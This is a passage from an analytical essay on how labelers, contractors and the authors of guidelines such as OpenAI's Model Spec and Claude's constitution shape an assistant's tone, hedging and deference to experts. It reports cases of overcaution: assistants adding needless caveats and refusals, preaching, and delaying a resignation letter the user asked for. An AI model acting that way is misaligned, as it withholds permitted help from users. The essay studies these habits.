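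Their agreement figures are also inconclusive. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is the rate the formula above predicts if each matched a common standard 84% of the time. A second group, hired from the same sources without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening for agreement with the researchers evidently wasn't what made labelers agree with each other. The screening may have selected people more alert to sensitive content, who noticed more to disagree about, or the unscreened group may have had easier pairs to judge.

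In another test, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and used the models to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data, so the tastes of particular labelers accounted for about three percentage points. We would expect a gap this small if all the labelers were applying the researchers' standard, but also if they had similar schooling or if most of the pairs contained one clearly better answer.

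### Extension, evidence or authority

The InstructGPT researchers overruled applicants' judgments during screening but relied on labelers' judgments to train the model. Coyne, of the University of Toronto, distinguishes three possible roles for a labeler's judgment and argues that companies often haven't decided which role it should play.

In the first, which he calls extension, labelers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. The labeler looking at the two answers about the brother should ask which the designers would choose. If they later disagree with her, they have no reason to keep her label.

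In the second role, labelers provide evidence. A nurse may know that an answer about a drug is wrong, and a group of ordinary readers can show whether a joke offends people. Designers who disagree with such labels still have a reason to consider them, because the labelers may know something the designers don't.

In the third role, authority, the labelers' choice counts because of who they are, even if there is no correct answer for them to find. Coyne compares labelers in this role to a "mini-legislature". He thinks they could have this authority if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the company had consented to follow their decisions. A single contractor doesn't gain this authority just by taking the job.

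Each role calls for different hiring, different questions and different checks:

| Role | Whom to hire | A suitable question | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold items and agreement scores |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement scores |
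| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold items nor agreement scores |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the assistant be allowed to write this? | Neither gold items nor agreement scores |

Gold items, which test labelers against preset answers, make sense under the extension model of labeling because the designers' judgment is the standard. They would defeat the purpose of hiring a representative group, since the company would be dismissing people for holding the views it had hired them to represent. Coyne classifies Anthropic's early project, which let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, under the evidence model.

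Coyne places InstructGPT under extension because of what the researchers said about their own preferences and because they selected labelers who agreed with them. He also notes that the project departed from this model when it asked applicants which groups' sensitivities they could judge, since this treats applicants as a source of evidence. The instruction to make answers "helpful, truthful, and harmless" does not specify whose idea of harm counts. One labeler might think of company policy, another of her neighbors and a third of her own conscience. Coyne suspects that vague instructions of this kind partly explain why labelers often disagree.

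His classification persuasively describes what the researchers were trying to do, but his own example of vague instructions gives a reason to doubt that they succeeded. A labeler can't extend the designers' judgment to a case if she has no idea what they would think of it.

Coyne's argument also makes it harder to separate labelers' norms from guideline authors' norms. If the aim is extension, he says, one would expect the labelers to be demographically similar to the designers. OpenAI couldn't legally select InstructGPT's labelers by demographic criteria, but tests of agreement may favor similar people anyway. In that case, labelers could follow their own taste and still give the researchers what they wanted.

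He does not object to labelers extending a company's judgment in matters of style. He thinks it is largely up to the company whether an assistant sounds excited or neutral, but that politically controversial questions require binding input from the public. He objects when a company presents labelers as independent voices while controlling their judgments, because the labelers then seem responsible for bad answers they had little say in. A class-based account that blames an assistant's manners on its labelers is similarly mistaken if they were only extending someone else's judgment.

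### How much compliance is enough

Labelers don't have to like a norm, or obey it perfectly, for it to dominate the data. Imagine a workforce in which only 30% of labelers would choose the guideline authors' style if nobody told them what to prefer. When the guidelines give a clear answer, labelers obey them 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, and whenever the guidelines give no clear answer, they follow their own taste. If the guidelines settle a share g of all cases, the share of labels that favor the authors' style is

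g × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) + (1 − g) × 0.3

If the guidelines settle 70% of cases, 74% of labels favor the authors' style, although 70% of labelers would have chosen against it. If the guidelines settle only 20%, the figure falls to 43%, and most labels reflect the labelers' own taste. The authors' style gets a majority once the guidelines settle about 32% of cases. So even obedient labelers influence how an assistant behaves when the guidelines leave many cases open.

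A reward model would apply these averages everywhere only if it couldn't distinguish cases that the guidelines settle from cases that they don't. In the first kind of case, 93% of labels favor the authors' style, and in the second only 30% do. A reward model that can tell them apart will learn both patterns. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the authors' style would score about 2.6 points higher in the first kind of case and about 0.8 points lower in the second. The assistant could then be formal and careful about medicine, where the guidelines are detailed, and use the labelers' preferred style for a birthday toast.

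A screening test might have 20 gold items and a pass mark of 15. A labeler who matches the key 90% of the time has a 99% chance of passing, while one who matches it 60% of the time has a 13% chance. If applicants are divided equally between these two types, about 89% of those who pass will be the more accurate type, and the average rate of matching the key will rise from 75% to 87%. The test takes perhaps an hour and raises this rate by changing who is hired, without changing anyone's mind.

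The test selects people who are willing to follow the guidelines, whether or not they share the guideline authors' taste. Gold items need an answer key, so they tend to come from cases where the guidelines are clear. The labelers in the imagined workforce match the key in 93% of those cases and would nearly always pass, even though most of them prefer the other style. Someone who ignored the guidelines and followed that majority taste would match the key 30% of the time and almost never pass. The test doesn't show how labelers decide cases that the guidelines don't cover.

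### Guessing what the client wants

Miceli and colleagues observed workers in Buenos Aires who, unlike the imagined labelers, did not return to their own taste when the guidelines ran out. A large local company had asked several labeling firms to count and classify vehicles in gas station video, and planned to give a contract to the firm that did best. The workers could invent the categories. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then argued about whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category.

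They also worried about what the client expected. A quality analyst told the researchers, "We try to guess what the client would value the most". Another worker recalled being sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, when she concluded that she "had been wrong all along".

Such guessing would extend a client's influence well beyond the written guidelines. If the imagined labelers guessed correctly and applied the authors' style everywhere as readily as they do where the guidelines settle the matter, 93% of all labels would favor that style, however short the guidelines were. But labelers can guess wrongly. A labeler in Manila may suppose that an American software company wants more formal English than its employees use. Her labels would then follow her idea of how professionals write instead of her own norms or the client's, and the assistant would learn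 that idea.

Miceli and colleagues explain the workers' deference with Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that people accept as legitimate and natural. It requires people to recognize somebody's right to classify things and to overlook that the classification is arbitrary, which for Bourdieu means that it reflects the interests of powerful people. They found both conditions at the firms they visited. Workers and managers mostly considered the client's labels self-evident and assumed that people higher up knew best. They took doubts to a superior more often than they discussed them among themselves. When the researchers asked what quality meant, the answers amounted to doing what the client expects.

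By itself, the workers' feeling that the labels were obvious is weak evidence of imposed norms, because almost anyone would call a dented door dented without being made to. Another project in Sofia is stronger evidence. The client wanted labelers to mark faces in photographs by sex, age group and ethnicity, with seven ethnic labels: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. Around 98% of the firm's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and the list had no label for people from that region.

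Even so, the workers on the project found the labeling straightforward. When the interviewer doubted that anyone could tell from a photograph whether a person was over 65, the project manager zoomed in on the skin around someone's eyes and said that everything was clear. These workers probably would not have come up with the same seven categories by themselves. An assistant's labelers could similarly come to see a cautious, impersonal answer as simply the better one.

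The interviews in India suggest that people can also apply a standard without believing in it. One labeler told Wang and colleagues that assigning an object to "no class" didn't mean the label was right, because the criteria were up to the client's "liking". This worker saw the arbitrariness that symbolic power is supposed to conceal but used the label anyway, which pay and supervision are enough to explain.

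The two kinds of obedience should affect an assistant differently. Labelers who have come to believe in the client's standard will apply it to cases the guidelines don't mention, while those who merely comply will do so only if they think the client is watching or if they can guess what it wants. Neither study can show which kind is more common among people who compare chatbot answers.

### Reinterpretation and resistance

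Miceli and colleagues' main finding was that workers hardly ever questioned the labels, and that even those who disagreed with a classification accepted the paying client's right to impose it. A critic could object that workers are never so passive, since people in every trade bend rules they find stupid, and labelers have opinions about what they label. The interviews did contain some resistance of this kind. One of the themes used to sort them, the struggle over what things mean, included moments when labelers subverted the official meaning.

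Wang and colleagues describe a client who rejected a set of street images because the labelers hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guidelines. One labeler objected that the two were hard to tell apart in some pictures. He also thought the distinction sometimes made no difference, since a car would keep its distance from a fence and never reach the grass behind it. His point was sensible, and the firm had hired him partly for his technical understanding, but his objection was dismissed as laziness. Only one of the 25 labelers described a suggestion that a client had adopted, and it concerned a magnifying-glass icon in the software.

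Workers on crowdwork platforms have resisted more openly. Díaz and colleagues describe Turkopticon, a browser add-on that lets Amazon Mechanical Turk workers review requesters, the people who post tasks, and Dynamo, a site where workers organize campaigns. These tools help workers avoid bad requesters and press for better treatment, but they don't give workers a say in which label is correct. A better-paid labeler may follow the client's guidelines just as closely.

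Quiet reinterpretation is harder to rule out, because workers who disregard the rules have little reason to tell an interviewer. Workers at the Sofia firm were even less likely to do so, because the company had proposed the interviewees and several spoke only limited English. Wang and colleagues found their labelers through a recruitment agency instead of an employer, and those labelers also rarely questioned the power of managers and clients. Widespread open resistance is therefore unlikely at firms of this kind, but the findings provide little evidence of what labelers do when no instruction fits the case.

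Training doesn't always remove differences in what people see, either. Díaz and colleagues cite a study of Twitter images posted by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Graduate students in social work were trained for the labeling task, yet their labels differed significantly from those of people with ties to the community. The students lacked local knowledge that the training hadn't supplied; they weren't resisting it. Someone who labels chatbot answers about an unfamiliar place or trade is in the same position.

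Comparing answers probably leaves more room for such differences than labeling images does. A reviewer can see whether a box fits around a pedestrian, and a script can check that no box is missing. It is harder to show a labeler that she preferred the wrong advice about a brother's debts. The Indian firms delivered images labeled with about 98% accuracy, while InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the image labels had been through several rounds of correction, while InstructGPT's labelers made their judgments independently.

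Because of cost, the InstructGPT researchers collected only one person's label for most comparisons. They therefore had no second opinion on most of the choices that trained the reward model, and depended on screening and instructions to keep those choices close to the ones they would have made themselves.

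## What labeling guidelines say, and who writes them

Screening, instructions and checks can make labelers apply a standard they didn't choose. Whether it is a professional standard depends on what the guidelines contain. AI companies keep most of their labeling instructions private, so the evidence consists of a few contractors' documents and the longer policies that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about how their assistants should behave. Some of these texts prescribe office manners, while others include instructions for the assistant to drop habits that critics consider typical of professionals.

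### Two contractors' documents

In 2025 the magazine Inc. reported on safety guidelines from Surge AI, a data labeling company that hires contractors through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech. According to Futurism's summary of the report, these contractors help train commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude. The guidelines, last updated in July 2024, cover medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content, and include verdicts on sample requests.

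The reported examples concern refusal. A chatbot should refuse to write an essay about gay people pushing a "gay agenda", but it should tell a joke about gay people if it isn't insulting and doesn't put them at risk. The writer of this rule added in brackets "protected characteristic", a term from anti-discrimination law. The chatbot also shouldn't answer someone who asks how to break into an office building, though it may explain in general terms how intruders avoid security. A labeler who would otherwise answer both questions, or neither, has to learn this distinction, which a compliance officer might draw.

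Futurism's examples suggest that Surge made the moral decisions, because it had decided these hard cases before any worker saw them. Futurism instead concludes that chatbots' conscience has been outsourced to exploited workers. Workers would have more say where the rules are vague, as with the rule against encouraging anything "illegal", since laws differ between countries. It is unclear whether any labeler used this document on a client's model. Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". The 2024 update fits poorly with that age, unless Surge was revising a much older text.

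*Example RLHF guidelines* is an undated sample from Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI. Labelers write a prompt in their area of expertise, rank the model's answers and explain the ranking in writing. They rank by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, much as OpenAI told the InstructGPT labelers to do for the training data. Mercor defines helpfulness as following the instructions and helping to solve the task. The sample has no rule on tone, hedging or referrals to experts, so a labeler who finds a chatty answer more helpful can rank it first.

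The prompts could still make answers more formal. Mercor asks for prompts with correct spelling and grammar, enough context, and questions open-ended enough to encourage detailed responses. Models tend to match the style of their prompts, so these will probably produce longer and more formal answers than "can i get fired for this" would. Labelers then choose among those answers, and having to justify each ranking may lead them to favor qualities that are easy to defend in writing, such as completeness, over charm or brevity.

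### The manners OpenAI prescribes

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 27, 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) includes advice on how to answer "Hello" and bans on helping to build weapons. *Model Release Notes* (OpenAI, 2026) describes revisions to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and the assistant's own limits. It mentions no change to the rules on tone, neutrality or professional advice.

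OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority that determines who can change it. In the table below, developers are customers who build products on OpenAI's models.

| Subject | Default in the 2025 edition | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Professional, like a colleague | Users and developers, even just by writing casually |
| Moral and political questions | Present the main views without taking a side | Users and developers, if they ask explicitly |
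| Legal, medical and financial questions | Give information, but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals | Developers, if they ask explicitly, but not users |
| Protected traits, such as ethnicity | Show no preference when helping with decisions, unless law or context requires it | Neither users nor developers |

OpenAI prescribes almost exactly the tone that critics describe. The assistant should be courteous and not overly casual, with correct spelling, grammar and punctuation, but it should also avoid sounding stuffy or using business jargon. OpenAI wants answers that a user could show to "a coworker, teacher, doctor, or the like". If someone writes "Hello", the assistant should ask how it can assist today, and "Yo! What's up?" counts as a violation. If someone writes "yooooooooo", "Yo! What's up?" is the correct reply and the formal one is the violation. Labelers don't need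 office experience to apply these rules.

On legal, medical and financial questions, OpenAI wants the assistant to inform users and add a short disclaimer, a suggestion to seek qualified help, or both. In the approved response to a user who asks whether to buy a company's stock, the assistant declines to give direct advice, says that index funds serve most people better, suggests a licensed adviser and offers to set out the case for and against buying. OpenAI rejects a response in which the assistant only says it isn't a licensed adviser and lists some factors to consider.

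OpenAI's examples about personal distress put less emphasis on credentials. When a user is upset because newscasters seem to read their thoughts, the approved reply suggests "a clinician or someone you trust". When a user is grieving for their father, the assistant mentions a support group as well as a therapist. So OpenAI insists most on professionals in fields where the law often requires a license.

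OpenAI's guidelines say that when the assistant is asked a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should explain laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If asked about higher taxes for the wealthy, it should give arguments for and against. But it should call genocide and slavery wrong, and it shouldn't feign neutrality where no "valid opposing perspective" exists. OpenAI leaves the assistant to judge which questions have no such perspective, and people with different politics would disagree about which ones do.

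How much the assistant should hedge is also less settled than it looks. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes: a confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose these are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected scores are

confident answer: 4p

hedged answer: 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

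With these points, hedging is never the best choice. Above 50%, the confident answer scores more, and below 50%, giving no answer scores more. Now suppose that a confident mistake about a drug dose scores −6 because it does so much harm. The confident answer then scores 10p − 6 on average, and hedging is best whenever p is between 50% and 87.5%. Both sets of points fit OpenAI's ranking. OpenAI asks for more caution when mistakes would do more harm but gives no numbers, so whoever grades the answers still has to decide how much hedging is too much.

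OpenAI also uses sample answers to convey style. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that good samples should show the desired tone, which is hard to describe in prose. People can learn more from a sample than the rule it illustrates. For example, OpenAI tells the assistant not to avoid discussing differences between groups. The approved answer to a question about SAT scores by ethnicity and parental education gives the figures, then adds that they reflect a "complex interplay of underlying factors", including socioeconomic status. The user hadn't asked about causes, and the rule doesn't require the assistant to mention them, but anyone who copied this sample would learn to do so.

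### Rules against preaching and needless caution

Critics often call the professional manner preachy, and the people who write OpenAI's guidelines share the complaint. OpenAI tells the assistant that refusals should "never be preachy". If a user asks for racist jokes, the assistant should decline plainly and offer other humor. OpenAI rejects a reply that proposes to "celebrate diversity instead". If a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, the assistant should say "Absolutely!" OpenAI rejects an answer that turns to marginalized communities and the work that remains, objecting to its "heavy-handed emphasis on critical reflection and activism". OpenAI also wants the assistant to write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification.

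These examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that guideline authors are trying to spread establishment-liberal politics. OpenAI's staff presumably wrote the warnings because they had seen, or expected, preachy answers. If so, the preaching came from something other than the current rules, perhaps earlier guidelines, the labelers or the training text.

OpenAI's Model Spec has discouraged needless caution since its first edition. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented that edition in May 2024, includes an example in which a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The ideal response lists some, and the non-ideal one is a refusal. The 2025 edition also warns against excessive hedging, repeated apologies and reminders that the assistant is an AI, because users may find them condescending.

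Even so, the assistant kept hedging. In March 2026, four years after its researchers had counted InstructGPT's hedging as a mistake, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that would reduce unnecessary caveats. This is evidence against the simplest guideline-author explanation, that assistants hedge because guideline authors want them to. The authors may still have caused the hedging by accident, as the researchers suspected had happened with InstructGPT.

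Other passages fit the Ehrenreichs' picture of professionals fairly well. By default, OpenAI wants the assistant to assume that users' long-term goals include learning and self-improvement. In one example, a user fed up with being passed over for promotion asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. The user had earlier named saving for a home and a stable income as priorities. OpenAI approves of an answer that puts off the letter, mentions the down payment and suggests other paths, and rejects one that simply provides the letter.

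The Ehrenreichs' term "benign domination" is harsh, but it describes this relationship, in which a courteous helper delays what the client asked for out of concern for the client's larger interests. In OpenAI's defense, the assistant relies on goals the user stated, and it should respect the user's decision once the user understands the concern. A friend might raise the same concern, but might also write the letter first.

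OpenAI also gives mixed guidance on the counseling tone. It says the assistant should begin by acknowledging the user's feelings in conversations about mental health, and it supplies phrases for doing so, but in its general rule on warmth it warns against "therapy speak".

### The authors, by their own account

OpenAI says dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose changes. Staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and global affairs comment on drafts, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Techyes quotes one participant, Laurentia Romaniuk of the model behavior team, as saying the company wanted to bring its internal discussions to the public.

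OpenAI has also drawn on outside specialists. According to its release notes, mental health experts guided an October 2025 update to how GPT-5 responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the rules for users aged 13 to 17 as grounded in developmental science and informed by expert guidance. In these areas, specialists can bring their professional norms into the guidelines directly, whatever the class of OpenAI's own staff.

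Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, which describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors and also credits Holden Karnofsky, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, "several Claude models" and many other people. Askell wrote most of the text, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, according to the contribution statement. Askell is a philosopher and Anthropic's head of personality alignment, according to the notes to *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast episode (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). The blogger Willison (2026) noticed that the constitution's acknowledgments also name outside reviewers.

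The jobs at both companies mostly match the Ehrenreichs' salaried mental work, but three entries in Anthropic's list of authors don't. Olah and Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, so they are hard to classify as people who own no capital. The Claude models are even harder to classify. Any wording or arguments they suggested could have brought norms from their earlier training, including whatever labelers had contributed to it, back into the guidelines.

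One philosopher wrote most of Claude's constitution, while several departments have to approve OpenAI's Model Spec. If authors' personal norms matter a great deal, they should be easier to recognize in Claude than in ChatGPT. The two assistants should still have similar habits if the authors' class matters more than their individual views.

Guideline authors don't necessarily start from their own convictions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (the earlier of two documents with that name) drew on sources including the UN Declaration of Human Rights, established trust and safety practice, and principles that DeepMind had proposed for its chatbot Sparrow. Somebody still had to choose these sources, and another author might have chosen a religious text or a trade union's rulebook. But diplomats and content moderators had already written much of the material.

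The new constitution depends more on how its authors think. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that thoroughly explaining the company's intentions and reasons makes good values more likely to develop in training. While a rule about tone passes on one preference, a long explanation may also teach the model which considerations count as reasons and which objections deserve an answer. This is closer to what the Ehrenreichs meant by culture.

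Other companies reveal less about who wrote their guidelines. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. All five companies aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. It was often unclear from the documents who chose these objectives, and developers seemed to choose on their company's behalf with little or no reflection. They rarely specified what to do when the objectives conflict.

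### From a policy to a labeling task

Claude's constitution is about 20,000 words long and would take more than an hour to read, so a company can hardly expect labelers to consult it for each comparison. Somebody has to turn such a policy into a labeling task.

The man who asks whether to lend money to his brother most resembles a user in the Model Spec who wonders whether to break up with a partner. OpenAI approves of "Only you can decide what's right for you" and rejects "Honestly? Yes." A researcher might turn this into an instruction to prefer answers that help users decide over answers that decide for them. A contractor's project manager might then add five sample pairs and some gold items. A labeler who would have told the man that he won't see the money again would then have a written reason to choose an answer that leaves the decision to him.

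The rule can change on its way to the labelers. Suppose the manager knows that this client sends back anything risky, and shortens the instruction to "don't give personal advice". Labelers would then reward the kind of bare disclaimer that OpenAI rejected in the stock example. The assistant would end up more cautious than the policy's writers intended because a contractor was worried about rejected work, even if the manager had no opinion about experts or hedging.

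Contractors may also write the first draft of a client's guidelines. Mercor wrote its sample in the client's voice, with phrases such as "our large language model", and included one procedure for clients who already have prompts and another for clients who want labelers to write them. A client could adopt most of this text and add only its own topics. But neither Mercor's sample nor the reported parts of Surge's guidelines can be matched to an AI company's policy, so they don't show what a contractor's staff changed in practice.

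Labeling instructions don't always come from published policies, either. OpenAI describes much of the work on the Model Spec as "translation", in which authors simplify existing work on behavior, safety and policy and make it more consistent. A norm could therefore appear in an internal policy, or even in labeling instructions, before it appears in the Model Spec. OpenAI also says that it wrote the Model Spec mainly for people rather than the model, and that the document omits some internal policy distinctions. The instructions labelers saw may have been stricter or looser than the published version.

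Anthropic applies its written policy to its model more directly. According to Rozenshtein and colleagues, the company uses its constitution both when it trains Claude on example answers and during reinforcement learning. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority, so any other training or instruction is supposed to be consistent with it. Models can also grade answers by written principles, so no one has to rewrite the policy for labelers.

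A company can change an assistant's manner without further training by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a system prompt update that would make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. Less than three weeks later, another update was meant to make the tone more "measured and grounded", but OpenAI didn't specify how. At least the first update required no new labels, though an outsider might have attributed either change to labelers.

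### Class outlook or company interest

Guideline authors write for an employer, so the guidelines wouldn't have to express the outlook of the professional class even if every author belonged to it. One of OpenAI's three goals for the Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, so that it keeps its "license to operate". Anyone hired to write the rules would have to serve this goal, whatever their class background.

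OpenAI's rule on regulated advice concentrates on law, medicine and finance, where licensing and liability matter most. It seems to reflect legal concerns more than a general respect for credentials, which would probably have led to similar rules about historians or child-rearing experts. The term "protected characteristic" in Surge's guidelines also suggests a legal or compliance concern, although people who care about discrimination for moral reasons use it too.

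Neutrality is good for business as well. OpenAI's sample answer about where to get a dog gives the advantages of both shelters and breeders. OpenAI rejects a more moralistic answer because it "might alienate those considering breeders". OpenAI also explains its neutrality by saying that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". The Ehrenreichs found nearly the opposite ambition among professionals, who thought experts should reform society.

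Chalkidis is blunter about such rules, arguing that writers on alignment often use the word "values" to present narrow service objectives as universal human values. This description fits a rule about greeting people politely much better than it fits a ban on helping with genocide.

Company interest is hard to test as an explanation for guidelines because it can explain almost any of them. One could say that OpenAI requires a disclaimer because its lawyers wanted it, or that it rejects a bare disclaimer because its customers wanted more. A fair test needs a case where professional ethics and sales conflict, as they do over flattery.

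OpenAI forbids its assistant to flatter users or comfort them with white lies, and it promises not to optimize answers for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit the user. A doctor or a teacher could endorse both rules, and they may reduce use of the assistant in the short run. But a company that wants hospitals and banks as customers needs a reputation for honesty, so the rules don't show which of the two explanations is right.

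The passage on optimism is more telling, because it expresses a view of technology that one would expect from a technology company. OpenAI wants the assistant to draw inspiration from the way progress and technology have "consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential for growth". Plenty of professionals would agree, but the belief doesn't particularly distinguish teachers or social workers, many of whom would dispute "consistently".

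The timing of revisions could also help separate the effects of outside pressure from those of staff changes, since the two happen on different dates. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reinforced a commitment to "intellectual freedom" about three weeks after a new US administration took office. OpenAI attributed the revision to outside feedback and its own research. The shoplifting example shows that OpenAI had objected to needless refusals well before the election, so politics can't be the whole explanation, though it may have affected the emphasis.

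The rules for teenagers, published that December, more clearly reflect several influences at once. OpenAI credited experts, while Curry (2025), in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, presented the change as a response to growing pressure over safety. Both accounts can be true, since pressure can lead a company to write a rule and psychologists can then decide what it contains. The employer's interest would then explain why the rule exists, and professional norms would explain why it has the assistant encourage teenagers to involve parents and other trusted adults or professionals.

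The strongest evidence that guideline authors serve somebody else would be rules that contradict the authors' supposed politics. In Brookings' political quizzes, the answers of every chatbot except Grok had changed little. Grok's result could come from an owner who overruled the staff or from staff who agreed with the owner, and a quiz can't show which. OpenAI's rules contain a clearer case. A developer may instruct the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the assistant should then argue that side when a user asks for its opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

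## What labelers add of their own

Even long guidelines leave many choices open. A rule to write correctly and avoid jargon doesn't settle whether an assistant should write "shows" or "underscores", or whether three paragraphs are better than two. Labelers decide such points by their own taste or by guessing what the client wants. In the hypothetical workforce described earlier, their own taste determined most labels when the guidelines settled fewer than about a third of cases. Labelers could therefore have a large influence on an assistant's defaults while following their instructions.

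### Labelers with few instructions

Anthropic once gave labelers this freedom deliberately. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how workers chatted with an early assistant that offered two replies at every turn, and continued with the one they found more helpful and honest. In a second task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers told workers that lying wasn't helpful, but otherwise mostly let them define "helpful" and "harmful" themselves. The researchers hoped that a large, varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

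OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labelers for agreement with its researchers. Anthropic's researchers did not screen their workers this way, and when they later compared their own choices with the workers', the two matched only about 63% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another, rather than with the researchers, about 73% of the time. The lower figure could result from workers following their own ideas of helpfulness, from careless work, or from pairs of replies that were almost equally good.

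This project gave labelers unusual freedom to apply their own norms, and it relied mainly on Americans, not on low-wage workers abroad. US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied about 80% of the data, and freelancers on Upwork, which has members in many countries, supplied the rest. The researchers had also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers and thought the quality considerably lower, though they made only spot checks.

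The researchers did select workers for their writing, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They reviewed the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their messages were. This kind of check probably favors educated people, who may prefer answers written the way they write themselves. A company that selects labelers this way could give its assistant an educated manner without writing any instructions about tone. Each of the 20 had also produced about 4% of the data on average, so one person's fondness for lists could slightly affect the assistant's answers.

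At least one habit came from the workers rather than the instructions. They often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, presumably because the links made a reply look well sourced. The researchers had asked them to reward honesty but hadn't expected them to check many facts. The preference probably came from not clicking on the links, so it is weak evidence of what the workers valued.

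Their taste may also have differed from that of professional writers. Anthropic hired professional writers to write the assistant's side of some conversations, and workers preferred the trained assistant's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. The researchers advise caution about this result. The assistant also had an advantage, since it had been trained on the choices of similar workers.

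### Ratings from different countries

More recent research shows that people from different countries judge the same material differently. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found only eight datasets of safety ratings that recorded where the raters came from, their age and their gender. They sorted the raters into cultural zones, groups of countries with similar values and histories according to the World Values Survey and other evidence. One zone contains both Guatemala and the Philippines. In six of the datasets, a rater's zone helped predict the ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. They estimated that about 10% of the items would probably pass as safe if the raters didn't adequately represent different cultures.

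But the zones explained only a small part of the variation. Adding them to the statistical model reduced the unexplained differences between raters by about 5% on average, roughly as much as adding the demographic traits did. Two people from the same zone can therefore disagree nearly as much as two people from different ones. The result is also little help with questions about class, because only one of the eight datasets included raters' self-reported socioeconomic status. If the Indian raters in a dataset had more schooling than the American ones, for example, schooling might explain part of the difference between the countries.

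A much smaller study found larger differences. For *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar asked three Nigerians and three Indians to relabel 1,095 short exchanges with chatbots, which earlier researchers had labeled partly with Western raters. The share labeled unsafe rose from 46% to 88%. Among exchanges where the chatbot gave expert advice it wasn't qualified to give, such as medical suggestions, the share rose from 36% to 81%. The new raters often objected to such advice even when the chatbot said it wasn't sure.

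An assistant trained by people like these would probably send users to doctors more often than one trained on the original labels. Critics count deference to credentialed experts among the habits of the professional class. Labelers from poorer countries could therefore make an assistant seem more professional, even though their pay and location make this seem unlikely.

But the study is weak evidence about Nigerians or Indians in general. All six raters had university degrees, and four lived outside the country where they were born. The three Nigerians agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance. In the category for unqualified advice, the earlier researchers had produced the labels with software and had people check only a sample, so the comparison is partly between people and a program. Ajayi and colleagues also counted a three-to-three split as unsafe.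 Their guidelines defined statements reserved for professionals as unsafe, so the raters may have been enforcing a written rule more strictly rather than applying a norm of their own.

### The word "delve"

The best-known claim about labelers' influence is that they gave ChatGPT its habit of using "delve". In early 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT used the word unusually often and that it was spreading through medical research papers. Hern (2024) wrote in *TechScape*, a Guardian newsletter, that AI companies send feedback work to countries where English-speaking workers are cheap to hire, and that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. By his account, workers used the word in the examples they provided, and ChatGPT ended up writing "slightly like an African".

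Demonstrations can pass on a word this way, but Hern gave no source for how common "delve" is in Nigeria. The one African worker he described lived in Kenya and had been a content moderator, so the example doesn't show that Africans wrote or compared ChatGPT's answers. A resemblance between ChatGPT's English and African English wouldn't prove that either, since the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang traces the similarity to the English he learned at school.

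OpenAI doesn't mention Nigeria in what it has disclosed about its preference labelers. InstructGPT's labelers lived mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the documented Kenyan work concerned toxic text. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, say that the identities of people who give feedback on language models are generally not public. OpenAI may have used Nigerian labelers for ChatGPT, but neither Juzek and Ward nor Hern identifies any.

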